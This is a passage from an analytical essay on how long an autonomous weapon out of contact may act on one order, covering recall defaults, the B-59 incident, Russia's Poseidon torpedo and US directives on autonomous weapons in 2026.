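That holds only if a recall and an order to proceed are equally likely to arrive in time. Headquarters can repeat a recall for weeks, but an order to proceed is useless once the target has gone. If repetition raised the recall's chance of arriving in time to 0.97, the weapon that continues unless recalled would make an unwanted attack only 0.9% of the time, and W would have to be nearly eight times M to justify positive control. Repetition doesn't help, though, if a ship passes before the weapon next checks for messages.

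### When the default should change

The chance that the government still wants the attack falls as the order ages. In the earlier model, with order-changing events at a rate of λ, it is exp(−λt) after a time t. Since messages fail equally often under both defaults, positive control becomes better once

W(1 − exp(−λt)) > M exp(−λt),

which happens after

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + M/W).

The table gives this switching time for several cost ratios and three of the rates used earlier.

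| M/W | 0.6 events a year | Four events a year | One event every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 days | 22 hours | 7 hours |
| 0.1 | 58 days | 9 days | 3 days |
| 1 | 14 months | 63 days | 21 days |
| 10 | 4 years | 7 months | 72 days |

Time here runs from when headquarters last confirmed the order, so each successful contact restarts the clock. The switching time therefore limits how old the information can get, and an onboard clock can enforce that limit.

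On 12 March the order aboard the submersible was eleven days old. With four events a year and a missed attack counted as one-tenth as bad as an unwanted one (M/W = 0.1), the submersible's default would have switched from attacking to holding fire on 9 March, and it would have let the frigate pass. Firing at eleven days would have been justified only if the government considered a missed attack at least 13% as bad as an unwanted one. A commander who thought the two errors equally bad would have wanted the default to remain attack until early May, if the orders had lasted that long.

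The formula assumes that the government definitely wants the attack when the weapon leaves, but a government that sends the weapon out as a precaution before a war may not. With M/W at 0.1, positive control is better from the first day whenever the chance that the government wants an attack is below 91%. With M/W at 1, the threshold is 50%. SAC's crews were in this position when they took off on unconfirmed warnings.

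Choosing the right default at the start matters more than changing it partway through. One example is a 90-day mission with no contact and four events a year, where a day of wrongly holding fire counts as a tenth as bad as a day under orders to make an unwanted attack. Continuing throughout is then as bad as 33 days under such orders. Positive control throughout is as bad as 5.7 days, and switching from continuing to positive control after nine days is as bad as 5.3.

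A weapon that no message can reach will never attack under positive control, so sending it would serve no purpose. For such a weapon, the calculation implies that the authority to attack should last about nine days. If the voyage to the strait takes longer than that, there is no reason to send it.

### How officers on B-59 read silence

Whether silence is a reason to fire or to wait depends on the weapon's default. With the probabilities used above, the chance that the government wants an attack starts at 70%. Under positive control, where the weapon needs an order to proceed, silence lowers that chance to 19%, because an order would usually have arrived if the government wanted an attack. If the weapon continues unless recalled, silence raises the chance to 96%, because a recall would usually have arrived otherwise.

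The Soviet submarine B-59 is the best-known case of officers in something like this position. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US forces were dropping signal explosives around it. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept group aboard, says in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that the air was so bad that men fainted and the temperature was at least 45°C. By his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach the General Staff in Moscow. After an unusually strong explosion, Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and the boat's political officer, and decided to surface.

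Much of this is disputed. Orlov's story appeared in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Blanton (2002) call his account of the order controversial and report that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given it.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, later said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but he placed the event after B-59 had surfaced. In an interview that the National Security Archive summarizes, he said that aggressive American actions convinced Savitsky that war had begun. By his account, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back, so the torpedo order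 never reached the officer in charge of the weapon. Neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed that exchange.

In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) did not describe his own part or mention any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He said only that a captain might have dived by instinct when an aircraft opened fire, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it.

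It isn't clear which default applied to the nuclear torpedo. The Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (2002) reports Mozgovoi's claim that only a direct order from the Soviet defence minister could authorize its use, which would be positive control. On another submarine, B-130, the officer in charge of the weapon's security reportedly told the captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. But the National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Under that rule, a captain who couldn't reach Moscow would have had to decide for himself whether the condition was met.

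Orlov and Ketov agree that Savitsky thought war might have begun, and Arkhipov confirms that communications with headquarters were unreliable. The crews got their news from fragments of American public radio and learned only after returning home how close the two countries had come to war. An admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

Silence alone probably did not bring Savitsky close to firing. The other three submarines had the same poor communications, and none of them fired. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) treats unreliable communications as one of several pressures, along with failing equipment. The lack of news seems to have mattered mainly because it left Savitsky with nothing to correct his first impression of the explosions or the gunfire. If Ketov is right, new information prevented the mistake, because Arkhipov stayed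 on the conning tower long enough to recognize the signals. Holding fire also gives an uncrewed vehicle time to get information that could prevent a mistake, provided it can receive it.

### The jamming objection

The American pursuit made it hard for the Soviet submarines to surface for scheduled contacts, according to the Southeast Missourian. The main military objection to positive control is that an enemy could block contact on purpose. An enemy that jams the radio link disarms the weapon without having to find it. General Thomas Power, who led SAC when Fail Safe began, liked to say that "without communications, all I command is my desk", according to a history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991).

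Suppose jamming cuts the chance of receiving an order to proceed from 0.9 to 0.2. A weapon that needs this order (positive control) then misses a wanted attack 56% of the time instead of 7%. The enemy has no reason to jam a recall, which protects its own ships, so a weapon that continues unless recalled still makes an unwanted attack only 3% of the time. With jamming, positive control is justified only if an unwanted attack is at least about 19 times as bad as a missed one, compared with 2.3 times without it.

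This objection is serious, especially for a weapon meant to deter, because an enemy who knew that jamming would disarm it might begin a war by jamming. Britain's letters of last resort are a response to a similar fear about a strike on the government, and the next section considers whether Russia's Poseidon might be one too.

The switching time reduces what an enemy gains by jamming. If each contact renews the submersible's authority to attack for nine days, jamming one weekly contact disarms it for only about five days, provided the next contact succeeds. The enemy has to block every contact for the rest of the war to keep it disarmed. With M/W at 1, the enemy would have to jam for two months before the submersible held fire. A government that fears jamming can therefore lengthen the period of authority without making it unlimited, though each extra day also prolongs the risk of an attack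 after a ceasefire.

Parties other than the enemy may also have a motive to jam. After a ceasefire, a militia or an ally that wants the war to continue could jam the recall, and a weapon that continues unless recalled would then continue its mission. Positive control is safe against this because jamming can't produce a valid order to proceed.

A weapon that attacks whenever it detects jamming could attack after the war has ended. Jamming is some evidence that the war is still on, since a government at peace has little reason to jam, but the vehicle may be unable to tell jamming from a storm or a faulty receiver, and the enemy's jamming crews may be slow to hear of the ceasefire. The rule would also let anyone with a strong enough transmitter set off an attack.

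### Waiting, withdrawing and defending

Besides attacking or giving up its mission, a weapon that receives no message can hold fire, stay where it is and keep listening. Jamming then delays an attack but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If each weekly contact has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% after four weeks and 83% after eight. Some targets will pass in the meantime. If there has been a ceasefire, the other side may also object strongly to finding an armed vehicle in the strait, even one that has stopped attacking.

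Withdrawing removes that danger. The vehicle could return home, as the bombers did, or go to an agreed place where headquarters can reach it more easily. If that place is five days away, each missed message takes the vehicle off station for ten days, so a navy with unreliable radio would get little use from it. But withdrawing after a fixed period of silence would make it easier to set the kind of treaty deadline discussed earlier, because both sides would know when the last vehicle out of contact should have left.

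The weapon could also fire only in defence. According to Burr and Blanton, B-75, another Soviet submarine at sea during the missile crisis, carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if they came under attack. The navy recalled it after President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. The order to defend the ships left the crew to judge what counted as an attack, the same judgment that Savitsky reportedly got wrong.

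Self-defence is also less important for a vehicle with nobody aboard. If the submersible holds fire while an enemy destroys it, the navy loses an expensive machine. But if it mistakes a signal telling it to surface for an attack and fires, it may kill the crew of a ship that was trying to avoid a fight. Letting the enemy destroy the vehicle would probably be better in most cases. Some governments would disagree, particularly if the vehicle carries secrets or nuclear weapons.

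### Different defaults for different targets

The United States didn't apply positive control to every nuclear weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* records that the president had authorized certain recipients in advance to use nuclear weapons in defence of the country, its territories and its forces. They could do so when "the urgency of time and circumstances" didn't permit something, but the published text omits what that was. Burr describes the arrangement as one of the most sensitive secrets of the Cold War. The Air Force didn't mention it in a film it made in 1963–64 about the president's tight control over nuclear weapons.

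The reasoning behind that decision fits the formula, whether or not the decision was right. A missed attack does more harm when the target is about to strike, and a high M justifies acting on older authority. A navy could therefore give the submersible a separate switching time for each class of target. The cost ratios below are invented, and the rate is again four events a year.

| Target | M/W | Attack without new orders for up to |
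|---|---|---|
| Warship firing on a convoy that the vehicle protects | 1 | 63 days |
| Enemy warship on passage | 0.1 | 9 days |
| Merchant ship with military cargo | 0.01 | 22 hours |

With these settings, the submersible would become more restrained in stages as its orders aged. It would stop attacking merchant ships before the end of the first day without contact, and would stop attacking warships on passage on the ninth day. Unlike a single time limit, this would leave it some use against an enemy who jams its communications. However, the vehicle would have to tell the classes of target apart reliably, and recognizing that a warship is firing on a convoy is harder than matching an engine noise. Commanders would also have a reason to describe as many targets as possible as imminent threats.

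A stored rule can depend on events as well as on the type of target. The Soviet submarine B-88 left Kamchatka on 28 October 1962 with orders to sail to Pearl Harbor and attack the base if the crisis became a war with the United States. It arrived on 10 November and patrolled nearby for four days. Headquarters then ordered it home and withdrew that order the same day. B-88 evidently had a working link, so its captain could expect headquarters to tell him if war had begun. Without a link, he would have had to judge that for himself, as Savitsky had tried to do two weeks earlier.

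## Russia's Poseidon

Poseidon, which Russia is now finishing, is a torpedo at least 20 metres long with its own small reactor. It could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an American coast with nobody aboard. It isn't publicly known whether anyone could stop it after launch. In 1962, by contrast, headquarters could still recall the captain of B-88 as he waited near Pearl Harbor with orders to attack if war began.

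### What Russia has claimed

President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon in March 2018, along with the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Liang and Karamitsu (2025), in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, report that he cited the American withdrawal from a 1972 treaty on missile defence and concern about American defences as reasons for both weapons. Those defences can't stop a weapon that arrives under water. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Putin said Poseidon was for use against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets.

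On 29 October 2025 Putin told wounded soldiers at a Moscow hospital that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said a submarine launched it with a booster engine, and its reactor then started, which had not happened in earlier tests. He said the reactor drove it for some time, but didn't specify how long. Cyprus Mail reported that he also said nobody could intercept it.

On 12 May 2026 Putin said work on Poseidon was in its final stage, according to Interfax's *Путин заявил о завершающей стадии работ над "Буревестником" и "Посейдоном"*. On 26 July he said Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). But Poseidon was also supposedly close to readiness in February 2019, and Moscow has since put the date back several times, according to Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon*.

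These remarks are about readiness and power, not what happens after launch. Vladimir Korolev, then head of the navy, came slightly closer in 2018 when he said the weapon would let the fleet carry out a wide range of tasks in distant seas close to enemy territory, according to Interfax. He didn't mention recalling it after launch, and his description would fit a torpedo that waits off a coast as well as one that goes straight there and explodes.

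### What others have observed or inferred

The submarines are the best evidence that Poseidon is a serious programme. Belgorod, which can carry six Poseidons, joined the Russian navy in 2022, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines designed for the weapon, left the shipyard at Severodvinsk for sea trials on 17 August 2026. Nilsen relied on Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. Khabarovsk reportedly also carries six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet. It still had to pass tests before the navy would accept it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026).

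Russia also built an earlier submarine, Sarov, with a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long. *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, an article from about 2019 on the naval website Covert Shores, argues that Russia had little money for submarines at the time and was unlikely to have paid for this unless it meant to test a giant torpedo.

The evidence for the October 2025 test is weaker. TWZ found no independent confirmation and few of the ship and aircraft movements that might have accompanied it. On the day Putin named, six unidentified ships were off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago that Russia often uses for weapons tests. Even if the test went as he described, running the reactor for an unstated time doesn't prove that the weapon can cross an ocean.

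Most published figures for Poseidon are estimates. Analysts believe it has a range of 10,000 km and a speed of about 185 km/h (100 knots), and arms control experts put its warhead at two megatons, according to Cyprus Mail. The state news agency TASS gives a lower speed of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 km/h), and the Covert Shores article also describes 70 knots as more plausible than 100. The reported operating depth is about 1,000 metres.

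Soviet designers worked on an earlier nuclear torpedo for attacking coasts, the T-15, with a planned warhead of around 100 megatons. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, told *The National Interest* that the concept made sense when long-range missiles were few, unreliable and vulnerable, but he saw little value in it today. Warrior Maven reprinted the article as *Just how much of a threat is Russia's Status-6 nuclear torpedo*. Poseidon's reactor is new, however. According to IGCC's *What new Russian nuclear weapons mean*, Poseidon and the Burevestnik would be the first weapons with both a nuclear warhead and a nuclear engine.

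### What is not publicly known

The largest gap concerns control after launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) describes a system combining remote communications with onboard automation, and notes that nobody like Arkhipov will be aboard to talk others out of a mistake. In the National Interest article reprinted by Warrior Maven, Bryan Clark, a former American submarine officer, said that Russia could in theory recall Poseidon, but that a mechanical failure or communications outage might prevent this. Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether it can be recalled.

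A communications link may not work throughout the voyage, because seawater weakens radio signals. At a depth of 1,000 metres, even a 76 Hz signal would have lost about 300 decibels, so the weapon would have to come much closer to the surface or carry some other kind of receiver. Russia may have solved this problem, but no public test has shown this.

It is also unclear whether Poseidon can loiter before attacking. TWZ infers from its nuclear propulsion that it should be able to cruise for extremely long periods. *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified* argues against this. A craft meant to roam for months wouldn't need such a high speed or a huge submarine to carry it, because the navy could launch it from a pier. It would need buoyancy control and thrusters for slow manoeuvres, but a schematic leaked in 2015 appears to show no buoyancy system. Western naval analysts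 mostly see Poseidon as closer to a giant torpedo than to a drone, according to El Español's *Así avanza el submarino Khabarovsk, diseñado para los torpedos nucleares Poseidón* (2026).

Sources also disagree about Poseidon's route. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Russian press claim that it might use artificial intelligence to evade submarine hunters, but they found no evidence that it could choose its own target. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton, whom they also cite, expects its route to be simple and fairly direct. If Sutton is right, its preloaded orders may be little more than a destination, a course and a command to explode.

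### How travel time changes the problem

Poseidon would take about 54 hours to travel 10,000 km at 185 km/h, and more than 22 days at a tenth of that speed. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it flies for only about half an hour, so the government that fired it has almost no time to change its mind.

The submersible in the invented strait may meet a ship on any day after its order is superseded, but Poseidon does its damage only on arrival. Its risk therefore depends on the chance that its order is out of date by then. The table applies the earlier model to Poseidon at two illustrative rates of events that would supersede the order. One event every 30 days might suit the weeks around a peace negotiation, and one a day might suit a nuclear war.

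| Weapon and journey | Time under way | Chance of an order-changing event at one every 30 days | Chance at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 30 minutes | 0.07% | 2% |
| Poseidon from near Bermuda to New York at 70 knots | 10.5 hours | 1.4% | 35% |
| Poseidon, 10,000 km at 185 km/h | 54 hours | 7% | 89% |
| Poseidon, 10,000 km at 130 km/h | 77 hours | 10% | 96% |
| Poseidon, 10,000 km at 18.5 km/h | 22.5 days | 53% | Almost 100% |

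The last column is more speculative because nobody has data on how often governments change their orders during a nuclear war. But the missile's flight takes less than a hundredth as long as the fastest Poseidon's trip on the long route, so the gap between them would be large at almost any plausible rate. The 10.5-hour figure comes from Horowitz and colleagues, who note that a launch so close to the United States would also bring the weapon nearer to American coastal defences.

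The 22-day voyage may not be possible. Clark pointed out that torpedoes are usually heavier than the water they displace, so one with a very heavy warhead would have to move fast and use its control surfaces to hold its depth, much as an aircraft uses its wings. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at a tenth of the speed the surfaces would give only a hundredth of the lift. Clark also couldn't see suitable surfaces on Poseidon. His comments date from about 2018 and assume a heavier warhead than the two megatons in most current estimates, so they make a slow voyage doubtful but don't rule it out.

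### Launch after a nuclear attack

Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, meant to hit the enemy after the first exchange of warheads. IGCC similarly argues that the new weapons strengthen Russia's deterrent without threatening America's. On this view, the order to strike never needs revising, because Russia has already suffered a nuclear attack and the weapon exists to retaliate. If the attack has destroyed the Russian government, nobody is left who might want to change the order. Before a war, the threat might even be more convincing if the enemy knew that nobody could call the weapon off.

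The case for Poseidon resembles the case for Britain's letters of last resort, but the letters are meant for an attack that kills everyone who could give an order, while Putin's stated fear is that American defences would stop Russia's missiles. Poseidon's reactor and depth help it get past those defences. If the president were killed, someone else would still have to order the carrier submarine to launch, or an order would have to be aboard already.

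The argument that the order needs no revision is strongest if the first exchange destroys both countries, but Russia's official policy covers much smaller wars. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the conditions in the 2024 version under which Russia might use nuclear weapons include an attack with any weapon of mass destruction on Russian forces abroad. A war could therefore begin with a single warhead on one base, and both governments would then have strong reasons to stop. If they agreed to a truce 36 hours after Russia launched a Poseidon from the Barents Sea, the weapon would still be about 21 hours from New York.

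Another condition is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or an ally. An order based on that data could be wrong from the start. If the missiles did not exist, as with the false radar warnings that worried the US Air Force in the 1950s, Moscow would probably find out within the hour. By then, a Poseidon launched on the warning would have covered less than 200 km of its route.

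Even if the link worked, Russia might not have anyone entitled to send a recall. According to Kristensen and colleagues, analysts believe that only Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch, and that one of the other two must sign Putin's order. If a recall needed the same signatures, a strike that killed Putin might leave nobody able to send one until a successor had taken over. The successor might want peace while a Poseidon launched on Putin's order was still heading for New York.

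Without a recall link, a Russian government that had made peace could only warn the United States. It would have to admit that it had lost control of a nuclear weapon, reveal the route, and hope that the Americans believed it. If they did, two days would be enough to move many people away from a port. The US Navy might also find the weapon, because Clark expected it to be at least as noisy as a submarine. He thought the United States had no good way to stop it at the time, though Jeffrey Lewis, another analyst in the article that Warrior Maven reprinted, thought it should be easier to intercept than a missile. If the Americans didn't believe the warning, an explosion after the truce would look like a deliberate second attack.

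If Russia launched several weapons, a link that usually worked would still leave a serious risk that at least one missed a recall. Belgorod and Khabarovsk could carry twelve between them. If each weapon had an independent 90% chance of receiving a recall, the chance that all twelve received it would be 28%.

### Launch during a crisis

William Alberque, a former NATO official, has suggested that Russia might launch a Poseidon at the start of a crisis in Europe. In Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν* (2026), which relays a Telegraph report, he imagines Moscow announcing that the weapon is already in the water and will hit American submarine bases if Washington intervenes. The aim would be to separate the United States from its European allies.

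Many events could make such an order out of date within two days. The United States might decide to stay out, which is what Russia wanted, or the Europeans might settle without it. Russia might back down, or Putin's colleagues might remove him because they thought he had gone too far.

The threat depends on control after launch more than the other two uses do. If the weapon attacks unless recalled and no recall can reach it, the Americans will lose their bases whatever they decide, so they have no reason to give way. If it attacks only on a further order and no order can reach it, it won't attack. Blackmail works only if the Americans think Moscow can both carry out the threat and call it off. Russia would therefore have a motive to claim it had a reliable link even if it didn't, and the Americans would have no obvious way to check.

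If Poseidon can't wait once launched, its speed gives the Americans at most two or three days to respond to a threat that Russia might prefer to keep open for weeks. Clark thought Poseidon poorly suited to this kind of pressure. A government can send up bombers where the enemy can see them and then recall them, but Poseidon can signal its presence only by exploding or by revealing itself in enemy waters, where somebody might tamper with it.

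Horowitz and colleagues point out that if a nuclear delivery vehicle can loiter before it receives authority to strike, its launch needn't mean that an attack is imminent. That would give Moscow more time, but an American admiral who heard a Poseidon leave its submarine couldn't tell whether it had been ordered to attack or to wait, and might advise the president to strike first.

### Waiting near a coast

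A Poseidon that waited off a coast for months would have the same problem as the submersible in the invented strait, but it would carry a two-megaton warhead. Anything that can make orders out of date on a long mission could do so here, including an arms control treaty that banned the weapon while it was at sea. At the worldwide average of 0.24 changes of leader a year, the chance of a new leader in Moscow during a year's wait would be 21%. That rate may be too high for Russia now, because Putin has already lasted several times longer than the average leader, but his eventual successor might know little about any Poseidons he had left at sea.

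Without a communications link, a waiting Poseidon would have to attack according to instructions stored on board. A fixed date would make no sense for a deterrent, because the weapon would start a nuclear war on that date regardless of events. A rule to attack when its sensors detected signs of war would be dangerous, because an earthquake or an accident might resemble those signs and nobody could correct the mistake. Waiting therefore makes sense only if orders can reach the weapon. Even then, Clark doubted that Moscow would want to leave a warhead where it might be lost or stolen.

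The physical objections to loitering apply most strongly to Poseidon. A torpedo that is heavier than water and has no buoyancy system can't hover. It would have to keep moving or settle on the seabed, and it isn't clear that it could lift off again.

Russia may have a more practical way to keep a Poseidon waiting than having it hover. Horowitz and colleagues mention reports of a version that launches from the seabed, which Covert Shores calls Skif. The torpedo would stay in its launcher until an order arrived. A stationary launcher can also have a fixed receiver, and perhaps a cable to the shore if it is in Russian waters. If it fired only on a fresh order, a change of government during the wait would matter little, because whoever held power in Moscow would decide whether to send one. The torpedo's orders would start to go out of date only at launch, when it left the receiver behind.

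## Rules on how long one authorization may last

The commander who sent the submersible to the invented strait on 1 March used one order to authorize every attack it might make until the end of the month. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons limits how long an engagement may take but gives no number of days. How much the directive restrains a weapon that is out of contact for weeks depends on terms it leaves open.

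### What the 2023 directive requires

Testing, training and doctrine must together give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned a timeframe but no area. The addition matters at sea because a craft can stay within the timeframe and still stray into a neutral country's waters.

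The commander chooses the timeframe, so a 60-day mission complies with the rule if the commander intended it to last 60 days. A submersible would break the rule if it left the strait, or if it was still attacking on day 61. The rule arguably also prohibits an order to attack "until the war ends", because a craft without a communications link can't detect when the war has ended.

A submersible out of contact can't get input from an operator, so it can comply only by ending the engagement. It needs a clock, a way to determine its position and a stored end date to do this, all of which most designers would include anyway.

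For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the design meets this time-and-area rule before formal development begins. A second senior review follows before the weapon enters service. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews. The rule would still apply, but no senior official would have to check that the weapon met it.

### Whether waiting is part of an engagement

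The directive doesn't define "engagement". Its glossary describes target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement", which suggests that an engagement begins only once the weapon has picked a ship. On this reading, the rule covers the minutes between choosing the frigate and hitting it, but not the weeks of waiting beforehand.

The narrow reading fits the directive's words better, but there is some support for a wider one, on which the engagement begins when the navy activates the weapon. A torpedo that is minutes from its target leaves little time to get more input from an operator, so the part of the rule about getting that input makes more sense if an engagement can last longer. The directive also lists tracking, identifying targets and the timing of fire as "engagement-related functions", though a function can be related to an engagement without being part of it.

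Which reading is used matters less than the date of the intentions. The table shows the result of each combination of reading and date for the frigate that passes on 12 March, four days into the ceasefire.

| When the engagement begins | If the commander's intentions on 1 March count | If his present intentions count |
|---|---|---|
| When the submersible picks a ship | It may sink the frigate | It must break off the attack, but only a message could tell it to |
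| When the navy activates it | It may sink the frigate | It should have stopped on 8 March, but only a message could tell it to |

If the intentions at departure count, the rule allows the attack on either reading. If the intentions at the time of the attack count, a weapon without a communications link can't reliably comply on a long mission, and reviewers should reject it or insist that it be authorized only for a short period.

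### Whose intentions count

The rule mentions commanders and operators but not governments. That makes little difference while a commander can contact his weapons, because he will change his plans when his government signs a ceasefire. The outcome is less clear if he hands over command to another officer on 10 March. The new commander is responsible for the strait but has never approved the submersible's orders and can't withdraw them. The directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, but the new commander is hardly directing a craft he can't contact.

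President Trump's memorandum on military AI of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), offers a partial answer. It orders a new version of the directive, partly to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which it defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority. "Succession" here probably means the ranks from top to bottom, but a chain of command normally consists of the people who hold the posts now. A weapon that still follows a departed commander's plan against his successor's wishes doesn't obviously respect that chain.

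A small change in the 2023 text may help more. Before a weapon enters service, the reviewers must verify that operators can use it under rules of engagement that are applicable "or reasonably expected to be applicable". The 2012 version covered only applicable rules. In a war with peace talks under way, a switch to self-defence rules is reasonably expected at some point in a 60-day mission, so the reviewers could insist that the submersible carry a second, stricter set of rules and a way to activate it.

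The department's ethical principles for AI seem less useful. They require the ability to deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but a submersible that carries out a superseded order is behaving as its designers intended. The directive also requires the human-machine interface to provide clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions, but it doesn't specify that these must work at a distance.

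### What became of the rule on lost communications

Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets an operator has chosen. The 2012 directive required that, if communications failed, such weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected.

The 2023 directive omits that sentence but keeps most of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon can now skip the senior review only if its makers do not intend it to operate as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A submersible that began choosing its own targets when its link failed would have such a mode, so it would need approval. The 2012 rule was much the same, because a weapon that did not meet it could still go forward with approval from three senior officials. The main loss is the explicit instruction to designers to plan for a broken link.

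Neither version would stop an attack under a superseded order. The 2012 rule allowed a weapon to attack any target that an operator had selected before the link failed, however long before. If the commander had selected one enemy flotilla on 1 March, the submersible could have sunk a ship from it on 31 March, more than three weeks into the ceasefire.

A long wait also makes it harder to treat a weapon as semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition includes homing munitions if their users' tactics maximize the probability that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A crew can do this fairly well when it fires at a flotilla it has just located, but not when it relies on a submersible that has waited three weeks. A navy that wants to avoid the senior review still has a reason to call the submersible semi-autonomous, and the directive sets no limit on how many days a weapon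 can wait before the label no longer applies.

### American policy in 2026

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which made the deadline 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet relaying the Washington Post. Officials must review the updated directive every year.

The memorandum might be stricter than the directive on weapons out of contact. It requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Under a literal reading of that definition, a submersible that listens for messages only once a week is uncontrollable for most of the week. Officials could avoid that conclusion by arguing that monitoring once a week is enough, or that a craft with simple stored rules isn't AI. The memorandum's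 stated aim is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so its drafters probably didn't mean to ban such weapons.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later to warn against a rushed rewrite. He said the existing procedures ensure that autonomous weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". This slightly overstates the control people have over a weapon out of contact, which can end its own attack but which nobody else can stop. He asked six questions, mostly about friendly fire, civilian harm and sabotage by adversaries, but none about how long a weapon may act on one order. One question was whether the United States had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, which would matter to a neutral state beside the strait.

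Also in June, NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. At present, a human starts it. By contrast, a human starts the submersible's mission, but nobody can monitor it afterwards. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". On a month-long mission without contact, that could be true only if the decision to launch counts as the decision to sink each ship.

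Much of the argument over the rewrite has been about definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) called for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A definition of "engagement" would be worth adding.

Congress has considered firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished by a Senate committee on 10 June, that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or terminate, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and include a fail-safe that enables manual control. The bill would also forbid the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would apparently rule out an American version of Poseidon that decided for itself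 when to detonate. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang called the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

The Senate bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could show how often orders go out of date, but only if staff report every case in which a target passed a weapon after the weapon's orders had changed. On a strict reading, the bill wouldn't require them to report these cases, because the weapon didn't fail.

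A monitoring rule also works only if someone does the monitoring. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the result is better taken as a warning than as a measure of how common the problem is.

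### A new command

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command is still only a plan, and sources disagree about whether it needs new legislation. Vincent writes that it must be authorized by statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law, though some of its budget powers may need legislation.

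The command could make it harder to tell whose intentions a weapon is carrying out. The Senate bill proposes a similar body that would prepare forces for other commands to use in their own regions. One staff might then write the submersible's software and default settings, while another chose its targets and area. Both would need to know about a ceasefire, and one would have to be responsible for recalling the submersible.

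The changeover to the new headquarters is also a risk. A submersible that left in mid-September 2027 for 60 days would be at sea when the headquarters opened. It would still be using the old codes and contact schedule, so the old staff would have to keep its communication channel open until mid-November or hand the channel over in working order.

### The UN talks

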